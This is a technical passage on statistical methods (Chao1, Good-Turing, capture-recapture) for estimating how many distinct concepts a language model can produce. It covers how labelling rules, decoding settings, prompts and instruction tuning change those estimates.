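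A lack of repeats is much better evidence. For any given number of concepts, repeats are least likely when all concepts are equally likely, so a lower limit calculated for equal probabilities also holds for unequal ones. If 100 answers name 100 different concepts, we can be 95 percent confident that there are at least about 1,650 in all. For 1,000 answers without a repeat, the figure is about 166,000. These limits hold only if the labelling rule counts paraphrases as the same concept.

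In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used the test in this direction to check whether small language models trained on strings from artificial grammars had merely memorised a limited set. For one grammar, they showed that there were at least 400 million distinct forms for just part of the structure. Repeats are easy to recognise in such a language, as they are with a fuzzer's paths.

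### More than two samples

Taking more samples doesn't help if the method still assumes that every concept is equally likely to appear. The Schnabel index extends Lincoln–Petersen to a series of samples. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) uses it to estimate how many papers a literature review has missed. The index multiplies each sample's size by the number of concepts already marked, adds up these products, and divides the sum by the total number of recaptures. Treating each of the 1,000 invented answers as a separate sample gives an estimate of about 120 concepts, fewer than the 150 on the list. Nasr and colleagues rejected mark-and-recapture for memorised strings because the strings are not equally likely.

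Other methods allow for dependence between samples. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) describes Lincoln–Petersen as a special case of a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of each expected count is a sum of effects. Its key quantity is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of appearing in one sample for concepts that are in the other sample and for concepts that aren't. Lincoln–Petersen sets this ratio to 1. In the invented example, 37 concepts appear only in the first half and 37 only in the second, so the number missing is

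(odds ratio) × 37 × 37/76, or 18 times the odds ratio.

With an odds ratio of 5, the estimate would be 90 missing concepts, the same as Chao1. But two samples give only three counts: the concepts in both, in the first only, and in the second only. These aren't enough to estimate both the odds ratio and the number of missing concepts, so the analyst has to assume the odds ratio.

Three samples give seven counts, which is enough to estimate how each pair of samples depends on each other. The usual model then assumes that the odds ratio between two samples is the same for concepts that appear in the third as for those that don't. Splitting the invented sample into thirds gives approximately these counts:

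| Where the concepts appear | Number |
|---|---|
| In one third only | 23 for each third |
| In exactly two thirds | 10 for each pair |
| In all three | 51 |

Under this model, the number of missing concepts is

51 × 23³/10³ ≈ 620,

compared with 18 from the two halves. If each pair shared 11 concepts instead of 10, and 48 appeared in all three thirds instead of 51, the estimate would fall to about 440. The model can fit all seven counts perfectly whether or not its assumption about the odds ratios is true, so a good fit is no reason to trust the 620. Using three different prompts instead of three parts of one sample would not remove this problem, because the missing concepts are exactly the ones for which there are no data.

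## When two outputs count as the same concept

All of these estimators start from the frequency counts, which depend on the labelling rule. If the rule treats a "foldable laundry basket" and a "collapsible hamper with a shoulder strap" as the same product idea, the two answers form one doubleton. Otherwise, they are two singletons, which suggest that many more ideas are missing.

### Labelling one answer at a time

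The simplest rule is exact match, which uses the text itself as the label. It works for memorised 50-token strings, but it counts "Flu" and "flu." as different concepts and makes nearly every long text a singleton. If no two answers have the same wording, the estimated missing mass is 100 percent and Chao1 depends only on the sample size, so any model that writes long texts would get the same figures.

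Normalised match removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as capitals and punctuation, before comparing two outputs. Some tasks also let a program check whether differently written answers are equal. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two answers to a multiple-choice question as equivalent if they select the same option, and two answers to a mathematics problem as equivalent if their results are mathematically equal, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer. Normalising still leaves synonyms such as "flu" and "influenza" counted as different concepts.

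An external identifier does help, because a reference work lists a concept's different names under one entry. Li and colleagues label theorems this way. Errors then come from the reference work, where "Fermat's theorem" can mean several theorems and a new product idea has no entry. Dropping every name without an entry removes theorems the model made up, but also real ones too obscure to have an entry, and the estimators rely on such rare concepts.

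### Comparing answers in pairs

For free text, researchers usually compare two answers and decide whether they match. One way is to use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts count as one concept if the cosine similarity of their lists exceeds a threshold. But texts about different things can have a higher similarity than texts about the same thing. For example, sentences about type 1 and type 2 diabetes may be more similar than the name of a disease and a long description of it.

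Two-way textual entailment is stricter. One answer entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and this rule counts two answers as the same concept only if each entails the other. "She has type 2 diabetes" entails "She has diabetes", but not the other way round, so the rule counts them as different. It tends to separate answers when one just adds a detail.

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a model sorts ten answers into groups and is instructed to ignore length, phrasing and expressions of doubt. The examples in its prompt treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest" as the same answer, and the Pacific Ocean and the Atlantic as different ones. These examples are part of the labelling rule, but they don't settle whether "diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" are one answer, and the model may not always group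 such pairs the same way.

*SePer* (2025) found that an entailment model agreed with human judgments of equivalence much better than word matching or language models trained as judges, and almost as well as GPT-4. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* includes a more detailed test. A person sorted GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions by meaning, with 100 answers per question. The table gives the share of pairs of answers on which each rule agreed with that person:

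| Rule | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, small specialised model | 85 percent | 89 percent |
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 84 percent | 80 percent |
| Embeddings, similarity of 0.95 | 82 percent | 77 percent |
| Embeddings, similarity of 0.90 | 79 percent | 80 percent |
| Embeddings, similarity of 0.85 | 66 percent | 76 percent |

In the last column, all answers to a question mean the same thing, so every disagreement is a false split. The specialised model wrongly separated 11 percent of these pairs. Six stray answers out of 100, each counted as a separate meaning, are enough to produce that figure. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would then be 6 percent, even though all 100 answers mean the same thing.

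### Why the order of comparison matters

If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Similarity above a threshold is not transitive in this way. Two ideas can each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a third idea but only 0.28 to each other. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and two such angles can add up to 74 degrees, whose cosine is 0.28.

Suppose A is a collapsible hamper, B is a hamper on wheels that doubles as a shelf, and C is a rolling shelf. With a threshold of 0.8, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. The number of concepts then depends on the procedure:

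| Procedure | Order of the ideas | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each idea with the first member of each group | A, B, C | 2 |
| The same | B, A, C | 1 |
| Compare each idea with all earlier ideas | A, B, C | 1 |
| The same | A, C, B | 2 |
| Single linkage: one matching pair is enough to join two groups | any | 1 |
| Complete linkage: all pairs within a group must match | any | 2 |

Many papers assume that equivalence is transitive. *Propaganda AI* (2025) starts a group with the first ungrouped answer, adds every later ungrouped answer that GPT-4o-mini judges equivalent to it in both directions, and repeats this with the next ungrouped answer. It never revises a group. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) starts with the most probable answers and compares each new one only with the most probable member of each existing group. Both papers state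 the assumption explicitly. Comparing every pair among 1,000 answers takes 499,500 comparisons, while comparing each answer with one representative from each of at most 150 groups takes fewer than 150,000.

Single linkage doesn't depend on the order, but even a low rate of false matches can merge many different concepts. Suppose a rule wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of different concepts, independently of each other. A singleton in a sample of 1,000 answers belongs to 999 pairs, so it has a 63 percent chance of at least one false match. About 38 of the 60 singletons in the invented sample would merge with other concepts. With complete linkage, by contrast, a single missed match can keep an answer out of its group.

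*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) allows for such errors by assuming that the judge links two answers with probability p if they mean the same and with probability q if they don't. It then uses spectral clustering, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them, so one wrong link usually has little effect on the groups. But a true singleton has no links inside its group, so the method has little evidence about singletons, the concepts the estimators depend on most.

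### How labelling errors affect the estimates

The table shows how different mistakes would change the estimates for the invented sample. The last column is the Chao1 total, which adds f1²/(2·f2) to the length of the list.

| Mistake | f1 | f2 | List | Missing mass | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 150 | 6 percent | 240 |
| 20 paraphrases of common concepts counted as new | 80 | 20 | 170 | 8 percent | 330 |
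| 10 doubletons split into two singletons each | 80 | 10 | 160 | 8 percent | 480 |
| 10 singletons merged into common concepts | 50 | 20 | 140 | 5 percent | 203 |
| 20 singletons merged into 10 pairs | 40 | 30 | 140 | 4 percent | 167 |
| 10 doubletons merged into common concepts | 60 | 10 | 140 | 6 percent | 320 |

The 20 paraphrases are only 2 percent of the mentions, but they raise the estimated total by 90 concepts. Splitting ten doubletons doubles the estimate because it increases f1, the number of concepts seen once, and reduces f2, the number seen twice. Merging different concepts can also raise the estimate. When ten doubletons are merged into common concepts, the list gets shorter, but the estimate rises to 320 because Chao1 divides by f2, which is now smaller.

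The missing mass is less sensitive, and its errors are easier to predict. Merging can't create a singleton, so a rule that only adds merges can't raise the Good–Turing estimate.

False splits distort the estimate more as the sample grows. If 2 percent of answers are wrongly counted as new concepts, 10,000 answers contain about 200 false singletons, while the number of real ones may fall as the list fills up. Chiu and Chao show this in simulations with 2,000 species, where each record had a 10 percent chance of being mistaken for a new species. The number of singletons kept rising as the sample grew, whereas without errors it eventually fell. They suggest using this difference to detect errors, and the same curve can be plotted for a language-model sample. A rising curve doesn't prove that the rule is creating false splits, though, because the number of real singletons also keeps rising if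 the population has a long enough tail of rare concepts.

### Research ideas and prompt instructions

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how hard it is to interpret a count based on embeddings. In its experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as bias, coding and factuality. An idea counted as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8, the threshold Meincke and colleagues also used for product ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5 percent, were not duplicates. The share of non-duplicates fell with each new batch, and their running total levelled off.

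The 200 is not an estimate of how many ideas the model could produce. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and asked the model to avoid them, so the draws were not independent. The prompt also contained ten research papers picked at random from a longer list, so it changed from draw to draw. Both features should have increased the number of distinct ideas.

The labelling rule had the opposite effect. Si and colleagues compared each idea with all earlier ones, including duplicates, so the last idea would count as a duplicate if it was too similar to any of the 3,999 before it. Chains like the one from hamper to shelf could therefore remove ideas that had little in common with any of the final 200. The ideas on a topic also followed the same format, which may have made them all more similar. We can't apply Chao1 to the result because the rule marks an idea as a duplicate without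 recording which concept it repeats, so it doesn't provide f1 or f2.

Si and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8 after looking at examples, which is reasonable, but a threshold that suits one embedding model and one kind of text may not suit others. Their embedding model is also old.

For each of five benchmarks, Spangher and colleagues had a model suggest 180 short instructions that might improve a prompt. They grouped the same instructions at two thresholds of Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "Answer in one short phrase" and "Answer with one short phrase only" share four of seven words, so their similarity is 0.57.

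At a threshold of 0.5, nearly every instruction was a singleton and the estimated missing mass stayed near 100 percent. At 0.25, the same instructions gave Chao1 totals of about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions. Spangher and colleagues conclude that how finely one distinguishes instructions, not the task, determines whether the supply seems to run out.

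Spangher and colleagues also point out that grouping by shared words inflates the estimated novelty. For example, "Be concise" and "No filler words" share no words, so they stay separate and add two singletons. Spangher and colleagues therefore describe their curves as upper bounds on novelty. This description is convincing for the threshold of 0.5 but less so for the looser threshold of 0.25, which merges different instructions such as "Answer in English" and "Answer in French" (similarity 0.5).

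The totals would be uncertain even with perfect labels. For HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, pooling all three sampling runs gave an estimate of 337 instructions, but leaving out one run gave estimates ranging from 159 to 498.

### How ecologists correct for false singletons

Biologists who identify microbes by their DNA have a similar problem, because a misread letter can make a known organism look like a new one. Allen, Bayles and colleagues (2016), in *Pipeline for amplifying and analyzing amplicons of the V1–V3 region*, measured the effect on a mixture they had prepared from 20 known organisms. They sequenced it twelve times and calculated the averages:

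| Data used | Types found | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences | 734 | 21,676 |
| Without sequences seen once | 28 | 41 |
| Without sequences seen once or twice | 22 | 23 |

Deleting rare sequences worked well because the mixture contained equal amounts of all 20 organisms, so hardly any real sequences were rare. *PCR Biases Distort Bacterial and Archaeal Community Structure in Pyrosequencing Datasets* also found that removing false types made Chao1 much more accurate for even communities, but that it severely underestimated the number of types in uneven communities, which samples from language models resemble.

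Deleting all singletons also makes Chao1 pointless, because with f1 at zero it adds nothing to the observed count. Its estimate for the invented sample would be 90. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used with amplicon sequence data*, warn that researchers often make this mistake because popular software deletes singletons by default. They also consider Chao1 doubtful when singletons are kept, since many of them are errors. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* recommends naming the software used, because one common program removes singletons and another keeps them. Some text-clustering programs label isolated points as "noise", and a researcher who drops those points deletes the singletons too.

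Chiu and Chao derive their estimate of the true number of singletons by taking the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind Chao1 one step higher, to concepts seen once, twice and three times. It shows that f1 should be at least 2·f2²/(3·f3) on average. Adding an estimate of how far this bound falls short gives

f1 ≈ 4·f2²/(3·f3) − f2·f3/(2·f4).

In one sample of viral DNA from pig faeces, 8,025 of 8,833 types were singletons. The formula reduces the singleton count to 2,831 and the Chao1 estimate from 62,057 to 10,261. Two other published methods gave totals of 1,990 and 846,113 for the same sample. Nobody knows the true number, so the comparison can't show which method is right, but the estimated total depends heavily on the correction.

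For the invented sample, the formula gives 29 singletons instead of 60, and the corrected total is 141, fewer than the 150 concepts on the list. If the labels are right, the correction removes about half of the real singletons. Chiu and Chao found the same tendency in their simulations when the sample was fairly small and the species were very unequal. The formula is also unstable. If 9 concepts rather than 12 had been seen three times, it would give 48 singletons. It can also give a negative number, and *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect diversity, had to adapt the method for this reason.

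The correction also assumes that f2, f3 and f4 are right. This is plausible for random misreadings, which rarely produce the same wrong sequence twice, but labelling errors are more regular. If a rule doesn't group "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" and the model uses the term three times, f3 includes a false concept, and correcting f1 doesn't remove it.

People who work with language models have a simpler remedy, because they can read the singletons. Comparing 60 or 80 of them with the rest of the list takes perhaps an hour, whereas doing the same for 8,025 DNA fragments would be hopeless. This comparison finds false splits. To find false merges, someone also has to read a random selection of answers from the large groups.

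### Estimating the number of meanings from ten answers

Some methods use the entailment scores directly in the estimate. They typically work from about ten answers to one question, often with no doubletons, so Chao1 is of little use. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* combines the coverage ratio with a second estimate from a graph.

The paper defines sample coverage as the share of all possible meanings that appear in the sample. It estimates this share as 1 − f1/n, where f1 is the number of meanings that appear exactly once and n is the number of answers. But this formula is the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of the meanings in the sample, so the paper's estimate of the number of possible meanings is usually too low.

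In the graph, each answer is a node. The weight of the link between two answers is the average of two probabilities from the entailment model, one for each direction. A matrix called the normalised Laplacian summarises these weights, and its eigenvalues λ show how clearly the answers fall into groups. The estimate is

Σ max(0, 1 − λ).

The formula counts meanings without a threshold for when two answers match. It gives exactly four for four separate groups of identical answers. For two answers joined by a link of weight w, where each answer has a weight of 1 with itself, it gives 1 + (1 − w)/(1 + w). That is one meaning for w = 1, two for w = 0, and 1.33 for w = 0.5, when the entailment model's output is inconclusive.

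The graph describes only the answers in the sample, so its estimate can't exceed their number. The paper uses the larger of the two estimates, or the graph's estimate alone if all the answers differ in meaning. The method therefore gives at most ten when ten answers have ten different meanings, although a sample without repeats is the most likely to have missed some. By the collision argument, ten draws without a repeat imply at least 19 meanings with 95 percent confidence, provided that the labels are right.

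The paper tested its method on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, comparing results from ten answers with a reference from 100. It measured the error in semantic entropy, −Σ p·log p over the meanings, and not in the number of meanings. The table gives the range of mean squared errors across the five models for two of the sets:

| Method | Biomedical questions | HotpotQA |
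|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.64 to 2.04 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Good–Turing coverage only | 0.96 to 1.31 | 0.08 to 0.56 |
| Combined with the graph | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.45 |

Good–Turing provides more than half of the improvement on the biomedical questions, and the graph the rest.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, test the number of meanings directly. Their method, SHADE, has four steps:

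1. Estimate the missing mass as (f1/n)·(1 − 2.08/n^0.7) + 4.1·f2/n^1.7, and divide the number of observed meanings by one minus this. If ten answers have four meanings, with two singletons and no doubletons, the result is 4.5, compared with 5 from the simple ratio.
2. Calculate Σ e^(−βλ) from the graph. An eigenvalue of zero counts as one meaning and larger eigenvalues count for less.
3. If estimated coverage is high, take a weighted average in which the graph's weight equals the estimated missing mass. If it is low, use a smooth version of the larger of the two estimates.
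4. Add a small correction for sample size.

They set β and the threshold for high coverage on separate development data. They then drew 100 answers per question from four small models on five sets of questions, took the number of meanings in the 100 as the reference, and tried to estimate it from smaller samples. The table gives the average error in the number of meanings:

| Answers used | Plain count | Coverage ratio | Coverage ratio and graph | SHADE |
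|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| 25 | 2.66 | 2.50 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.14 |

Pan and colleagues emphasise the gain at five answers, where SHADE's error is 19 percent lower than that of the earlier combination. The difference is only 2 percent at ten answers but 17 percent at fifty. SHADE also does slightly worse with ten answers than with five, which they attribute to mixing very different questions.

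Some of the gain with five answers may come simply from higher estimates. Five answers usually miss meanings that appear among 100, so any method that adds a few to the plain count will tend to do better than it. SHADE's graph formula adds to the count even when the groups are perfectly clear. For example, ten answers in four such groups give 4 + 6·e^(−β), which is always more than four.

The reference also counts only the meanings in 100 answers, not the total number of meanings, so SHADE's task with ten answers is closer to a forecast at t = 9. If the same entailment model groups both the small sample and the 100 answers, its mistakes affect both counts. A rule that splits paraphrases could then get a low error while greatly overstating the number of meanings.

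Better counts didn't always help detect wrong answers, which is the practical aim. Pan and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one. With five answers, the rate was 69 percent for SHADE and 68 percent for the plain count of meanings. With ten, SHADE stayed at 69 percent and the plain count rose to 70.

### Reporting several levels of detail

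Often no single level of detail is right for every use. A doctor who wants a list of possible diagnoses needs to keep type 1 and type 2 diabetes separate, but someone checking whether a model's outputs leave out whole areas of medicine doesn't. A practical solution is to build a tree of groups by repeatedly merging the two most similar ones, and to report results at several levels of the tree.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) groups cruxes, the questions on which a model's answer depends, at levels ranging from a few broad categories to one crux per group. At each level, it compares the sets of cruxes that different methods produce. It also checks its grouping procedure against another language model's judgments of 2,000 pairs.

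For an estimate of missing concepts, the report could look like this invented example, in which the second row is the familiar sample of 1,000 answers:

| Level | List | f1 | f2 | Missing mass | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 620 | 540 | 40 | 54 percent | 4,265 |
| Disease | 150 | 60 | 20 | 6 percent | 240 |
| Family of diseases | 45 | 6 | 5 | 0.6 percent | 49 |
| Organ system | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 percent | 14 |

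The model has probably named almost every family of diseases it will name for this prompt, but it still has many individual diseases left to name and an enormous number of ways to phrase them. A reader who saw only one row could easily misjudge how much the model has left to produce.

Comparisons between models also need to be repeated at several levels and thresholds. A model that names thirty kinds of cancer and little else may name more diseases than one that names two from each of ten families, but cover fewer families. If the ranking changes with the level, neither model has the larger repertoire in general. If it stays the same at every reasonable level and threshold, the labelling rule probably doesn't explain the difference.

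## How prompts and decoding settings change what is counted

Even with a perfect labelling rule, the frequency counts depend on how we draw the answers. Each estimate describes one population of answers, and the model, prompt, chat template, temperature and truncation rule together determine its probabilities. A chat template marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. A truncation rule, such as top-p, excludes low-probability tokens from sampling. Two estimates for the same model under different settings can therefore differ widely without either being wrong.

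### Low temperatures and missing tails

Suppose a model answers every request with a single token that names a disease. Ten common diseases have a probability of 6 percent each, 100 less common ones 0.3 percent each, and 1,000 rare ones 0.01 percent each. The table shows what 1,000 answers would contain on average at different settings. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens.

| Setting | Diseases that can appear | List | f1 | f2 | Missing mass | Chao1 |
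|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 1,110 | 533 | 334 | 111 | 33.4 percent | 1,034 |
| Temperature 1 | 1,110 | 200 | 105 | 27 | 10.5 percent | 407 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1,110 | 89 | 45 | 22 | 4.5 percent | 137 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1,110 | 32 | 19 | 2.3 | 1.9 percent | 113 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 110 | 106 | 12 | 20 | 1.2 percent | 110 |
| Temperature 1, top-k 50 | 50 | 49 | 3 | 5 | 0.3 percent | 50 |

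(The last two columns use the counts before rounding.)

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the number of singletons from 105 to 19 and the Chao1 estimate of the total from 407 to 113. The model can still produce all 1,110 diseases, but each rare one now appears about once in 3.7 million answers. Chao1 is still a lower bound, but it is much further below the true total.

Top-p 0.9 removes the 1,000 rare diseases. The sample then looks almost complete, with 106 diseases seen and an estimated total of 110. That estimate is correct for the truncated population, but a model that had never learned the rare diseases would produce the same counts, so we could not distinguish the two models at this setting however many more samples we drew.

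Temperature 2 gives nearly the right total, but in a real model it also makes nonsensical tokens more likely, and the labelling rule may count the nonsense as new concepts.

Temperature and top-p also interact, because software usually applies the temperature first. In the example, top-p 0.9 leaves 10 diseases at temperature 0.5, 110 at temperature 1 and 931 at temperature 2. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) likewise found, in text from ten models, that top-p keeps more tokens at temperature 2 than at temperature 1. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, since temperature doesn't change their order.

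Most answers are longer than one token, and truncation applies at every step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 3 percent as a typical probability for the tail of unlikely tokens. If a rule removed 3 percent at each of 100 steps, only 0.97^100, or about 5 percent, of the texts drawn from the full probabilities would contain none of the removed tokens. Many of the other 95 percent are probably unusual wordings of common concepts, which the model can still express in other words, but some contain rare names. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which proposes its own truncation rule, acknowledges that any aggressive truncation may remove a correct answer if it is a very rare name to which the model gives no more probability than noise.

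*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes ε-sampling, which keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold resembles the floor that defines an effective support, but it applies to tokens, not concepts.

With an open model, we can check whether truncation has removed a particular concept. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures how often the next word in human-written text is one that a truncation rule would have excluded. We can apply the same test to a list of known rare diseases by feeding the model each name token by token and checking whether the rule keeps every token. If the rule excludes any of them, the model can't produce that name in that context.

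In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) changed only GPT-2's decoding rule, and its output of rare words ranged from none to 1.27 times the human rate. They defined rare words as those occurring fewer than about ten times per million words of English, which make up about 12 percent of their human comparison text. They also tested LLaDA, a model that fills in words in parallel. It used 5,755 distinct words per 100,000 when it always took the most likely word, and 28,599 when it filled positions in random order at temperature 1. A vocabulary estimate for either model would mostly reflect the decoding settings.

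### Lists and conversations

When a model is asked for twenty diseases, it lists mostly different ones, so the items are not independent draws. Suppose a model can name only twenty diseases and lists them all in its first response. If we treat the items as separate draws, we have twenty singletons and no doubletons. The estimated missing mass is then 100 percent, and the form of Chao1 usually used when there are no doubletons gives 190 missing diseases, although none is missing.

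The response should therefore be the sampling unit, as it is in Chao2. A second identical response would then reduce the estimate of unseen concepts to zero. Fifty lists of twenty items also count as fifty draws, not 1,000. If a given disease appears in none of the fifty lists, the rule of three shows only that it appears in fewer than about 6 percent of lists.

Asking for lists also changes the population. In the example with 1,110 diseases, twenty separate answers at temperature 1 contain two of the rare diseases on average. A list of twenty contains three if the model simply skips the diseases it has already named, because each common disease can appear only once. Lists can be a good way to find rare concepts, but we can't learn from them how often those concepts appear in single answers.

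A real model may depart further from independent draws. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave models target probabilities, such as 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. In one set of tests, they compared separate calls for one answer each with a single call for a whole list of answers. The error, measured as the share of probability in the wrong place, averaged 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for lists. The model seems to compose a list to have the right proportions, which independent draws would match only roughly.

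Responses depend on each other when earlier ones stay in the conversation. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared independent sampling with requesting all the responses at once and with generating them one by one, keeping the earlier ones in the context. For the same budget, both alternatives to independent sampling gave more diverse responses of comparable quality. This is useful for getting a long list, but fewer repeats inflate the estimates, as with GPT-4's product ideas.

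Earlier answers can also make a model's later text less varied. *From Simulation to Enaction* measured entropy, the spread of the probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 when it continued its own chat responses, roughly equivalent to having one possible token, and 1.74 on ordinary web text, roughly equivalent to having six equally likely ones. These two cases also differ in format and kind of text, but in a separate test that kept the format the same, each of five models had lower entropy on its own responses than on the other models' responses. A long conversation could therefore make the estimate too high or too low, and the counts alone don't show which.

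### Sampling without a topic

Unconditioned sampling reduces the prompt's influence by using either no prompt or one that names no topic. Kwon and Zou used it in a February 2026 study of sixteen open models from four families. They wrote 36 openings in six styles, ranging from "Let's break this down." to bare punctuation. They then drew 16,000 texts from each model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, without a chat template, and started each text with a randomly chosen opening. About 6.8 percent of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, and Kwon and Zou kept only the part of those texts before the repetition. One of the sixteen models, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled all the texts.

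Excluding texts without a usable label, 123 categories had at least 50 texts each and together covered 98.6 percent of the data. These categories range from physics and law to cooking and archaeology.

The mix of topics differed widely between model families. Programming and mathematics made up 52 percent of GPT-OSS's texts, but only 23 percent of Qwen's and 20 percent of DeepSeek's. Llama produced more texts about literature (9.1 percent), psychology (7.6 percent) and philosophy (6.7 percent), and Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions. Religion accounted for 4.6 percent of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05 percent of GPT-OSS's. In a sample of 1,000 texts, we would expect about 46 on religion from DeepSeek and probably none from GPT-OSS.

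The openings name no topic, but they influence which topics the model writes about. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational openings and bare punctuation, while openings such as "This article presents," led more often to medicine and biology. Different openings in the same style gave similar results, so the style probably matters more than the exact words.

The chat template also affects how varied the answers are. Kwon and Zou asked each of fourteen models 50 times for a metaphor about time. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Kwon and Zou give only examples and a plot of the texts' embeddings, so we can't tell how many more metaphors the models produced without the template.

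The published figures are less informative about rare categories. Of the 246,318 labelled texts, 1.4 percent, or about 3,450, fall outside the 123 categories. Each of the remaining categories has at most 49 texts, so there are at least 70 of them and at most 3,450. All the singletons are among these 3,450 texts, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass can't exceed 1.4 percent.

The total could vary widely, depending on how the texts are divided among categories. If the 3,450 texts belong to about 70 categories of 49 texts each, there are no singletons and Chao1 adds no categories to the observed count. If they include 3,000 singletons and 200 doubletons, it adds 22,500. Kwon and Zou have released their texts, so anyone can count the singletons and doubletons to see which case is closer.

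Unreliable labels would limit the value of that count. Kwon and Zou relabelled 32,768 texts with two other models, and any two of the three labellers agreed on the category for only 72 to 75 percent of the texts. This figure excludes disagreements such as "sport" versus "sports", because they merged those labels by hand before comparing. Labelling mistakes could therefore easily account for many of the categories in the last 1.4 percent.

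The pooled counts also combine texts from 16 models and 36 openings. A category that is rare in the pool may be common in one model, so an estimate for a particular model should use only that model's texts. With roughly 15,400 labelled texts per model, we can be 95 percent confident that no unseen category has a probability above about one in 1,500. This limit applies to broad categories such as mathematics, not to individual theorems, and only to sampling at top-p 0.9. We can't tell from the texts what that setting excluded.

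### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Training a base model to follow instructions also changes the population. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, this training narrowed the range of topics and increased the share of answers on the most common one. Other 2026 studies find the same narrowing when the prompt asks for a random choice.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, used 4,442 prompts of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly". They drew 30 answers to each and called a model biased on a prompt if one answer made up more than 65 percent of them. The share of biased prompts rose with each stage of training for Olmo-3-7B, an open model:

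| Stage | Biased prompts |
|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8 percent |
| After training on example answers | 35.8 percent |
| After training on preferences between answers | 46.2 percent |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 51.5 percent |

The share was 54.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 77.7 percent for Sonnet 5, so the problem is not limited to small open models.

Vo and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, which exaggerates such preferences. If a model gives its favorite answer a probability of 50 percent at temperature 1 and splits the rest equally among ten others, the favorite rises to 82 percent at temperature 0.6. Many of the biased prompts might therefore not count as biased at temperature 1. The increase from stage to stage is harder to explain by temperature, since every stage used the same one. The base model did need a different prompt format, however.

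They also tested whether the favorite answer persists when the request is reworded. Olmo-3-7B, after training on example answers, gave the monarch butterfly in all 30 direct answers and in 93 percent of answers to reworded requests, such as one for a butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73 percent of direct answers but in only 13 percent of answers to reworded requests, where 3 was the most common answer. Across four models, only about a quarter of the biases persisted after rewording. Thirty monarchs in a row give an estimated missing mass of zero, but we can only find out whether that holds for other wordings by sampling answers to them.

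Jang and colleagues found similar preferences in GPT-4o at temperature 1. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls. For numbers from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of calls. If 7 has about that probability as a token, top-p 0.9 would remove the other nine numbers, and every estimate of how many numbers the model can name would be one.

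A model can often describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls, yet it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution. On some of these tasks, the best answer was more than e^14 times as likely as the second best, so the second would appear less than once in 1.2 million draws. Even at temperature 2, the highest the service allows, it would appear less than once in 1,000 draws, so a sample of ordinary size would probably miss it.

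The base models were better at this but still unreliable. Over five tasks, the average share of probability in the wrong place was 0.19 for the base Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 for the instruction-tuned version. For Mistral-7B it was 0.20 and 0.45, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.20 and 0.54. Training the Qwen base model on trillions more tokens without instructions, mostly for coding, did not increase the error. This suggests that instruction training causes the narrowing, rather than additional training in general.

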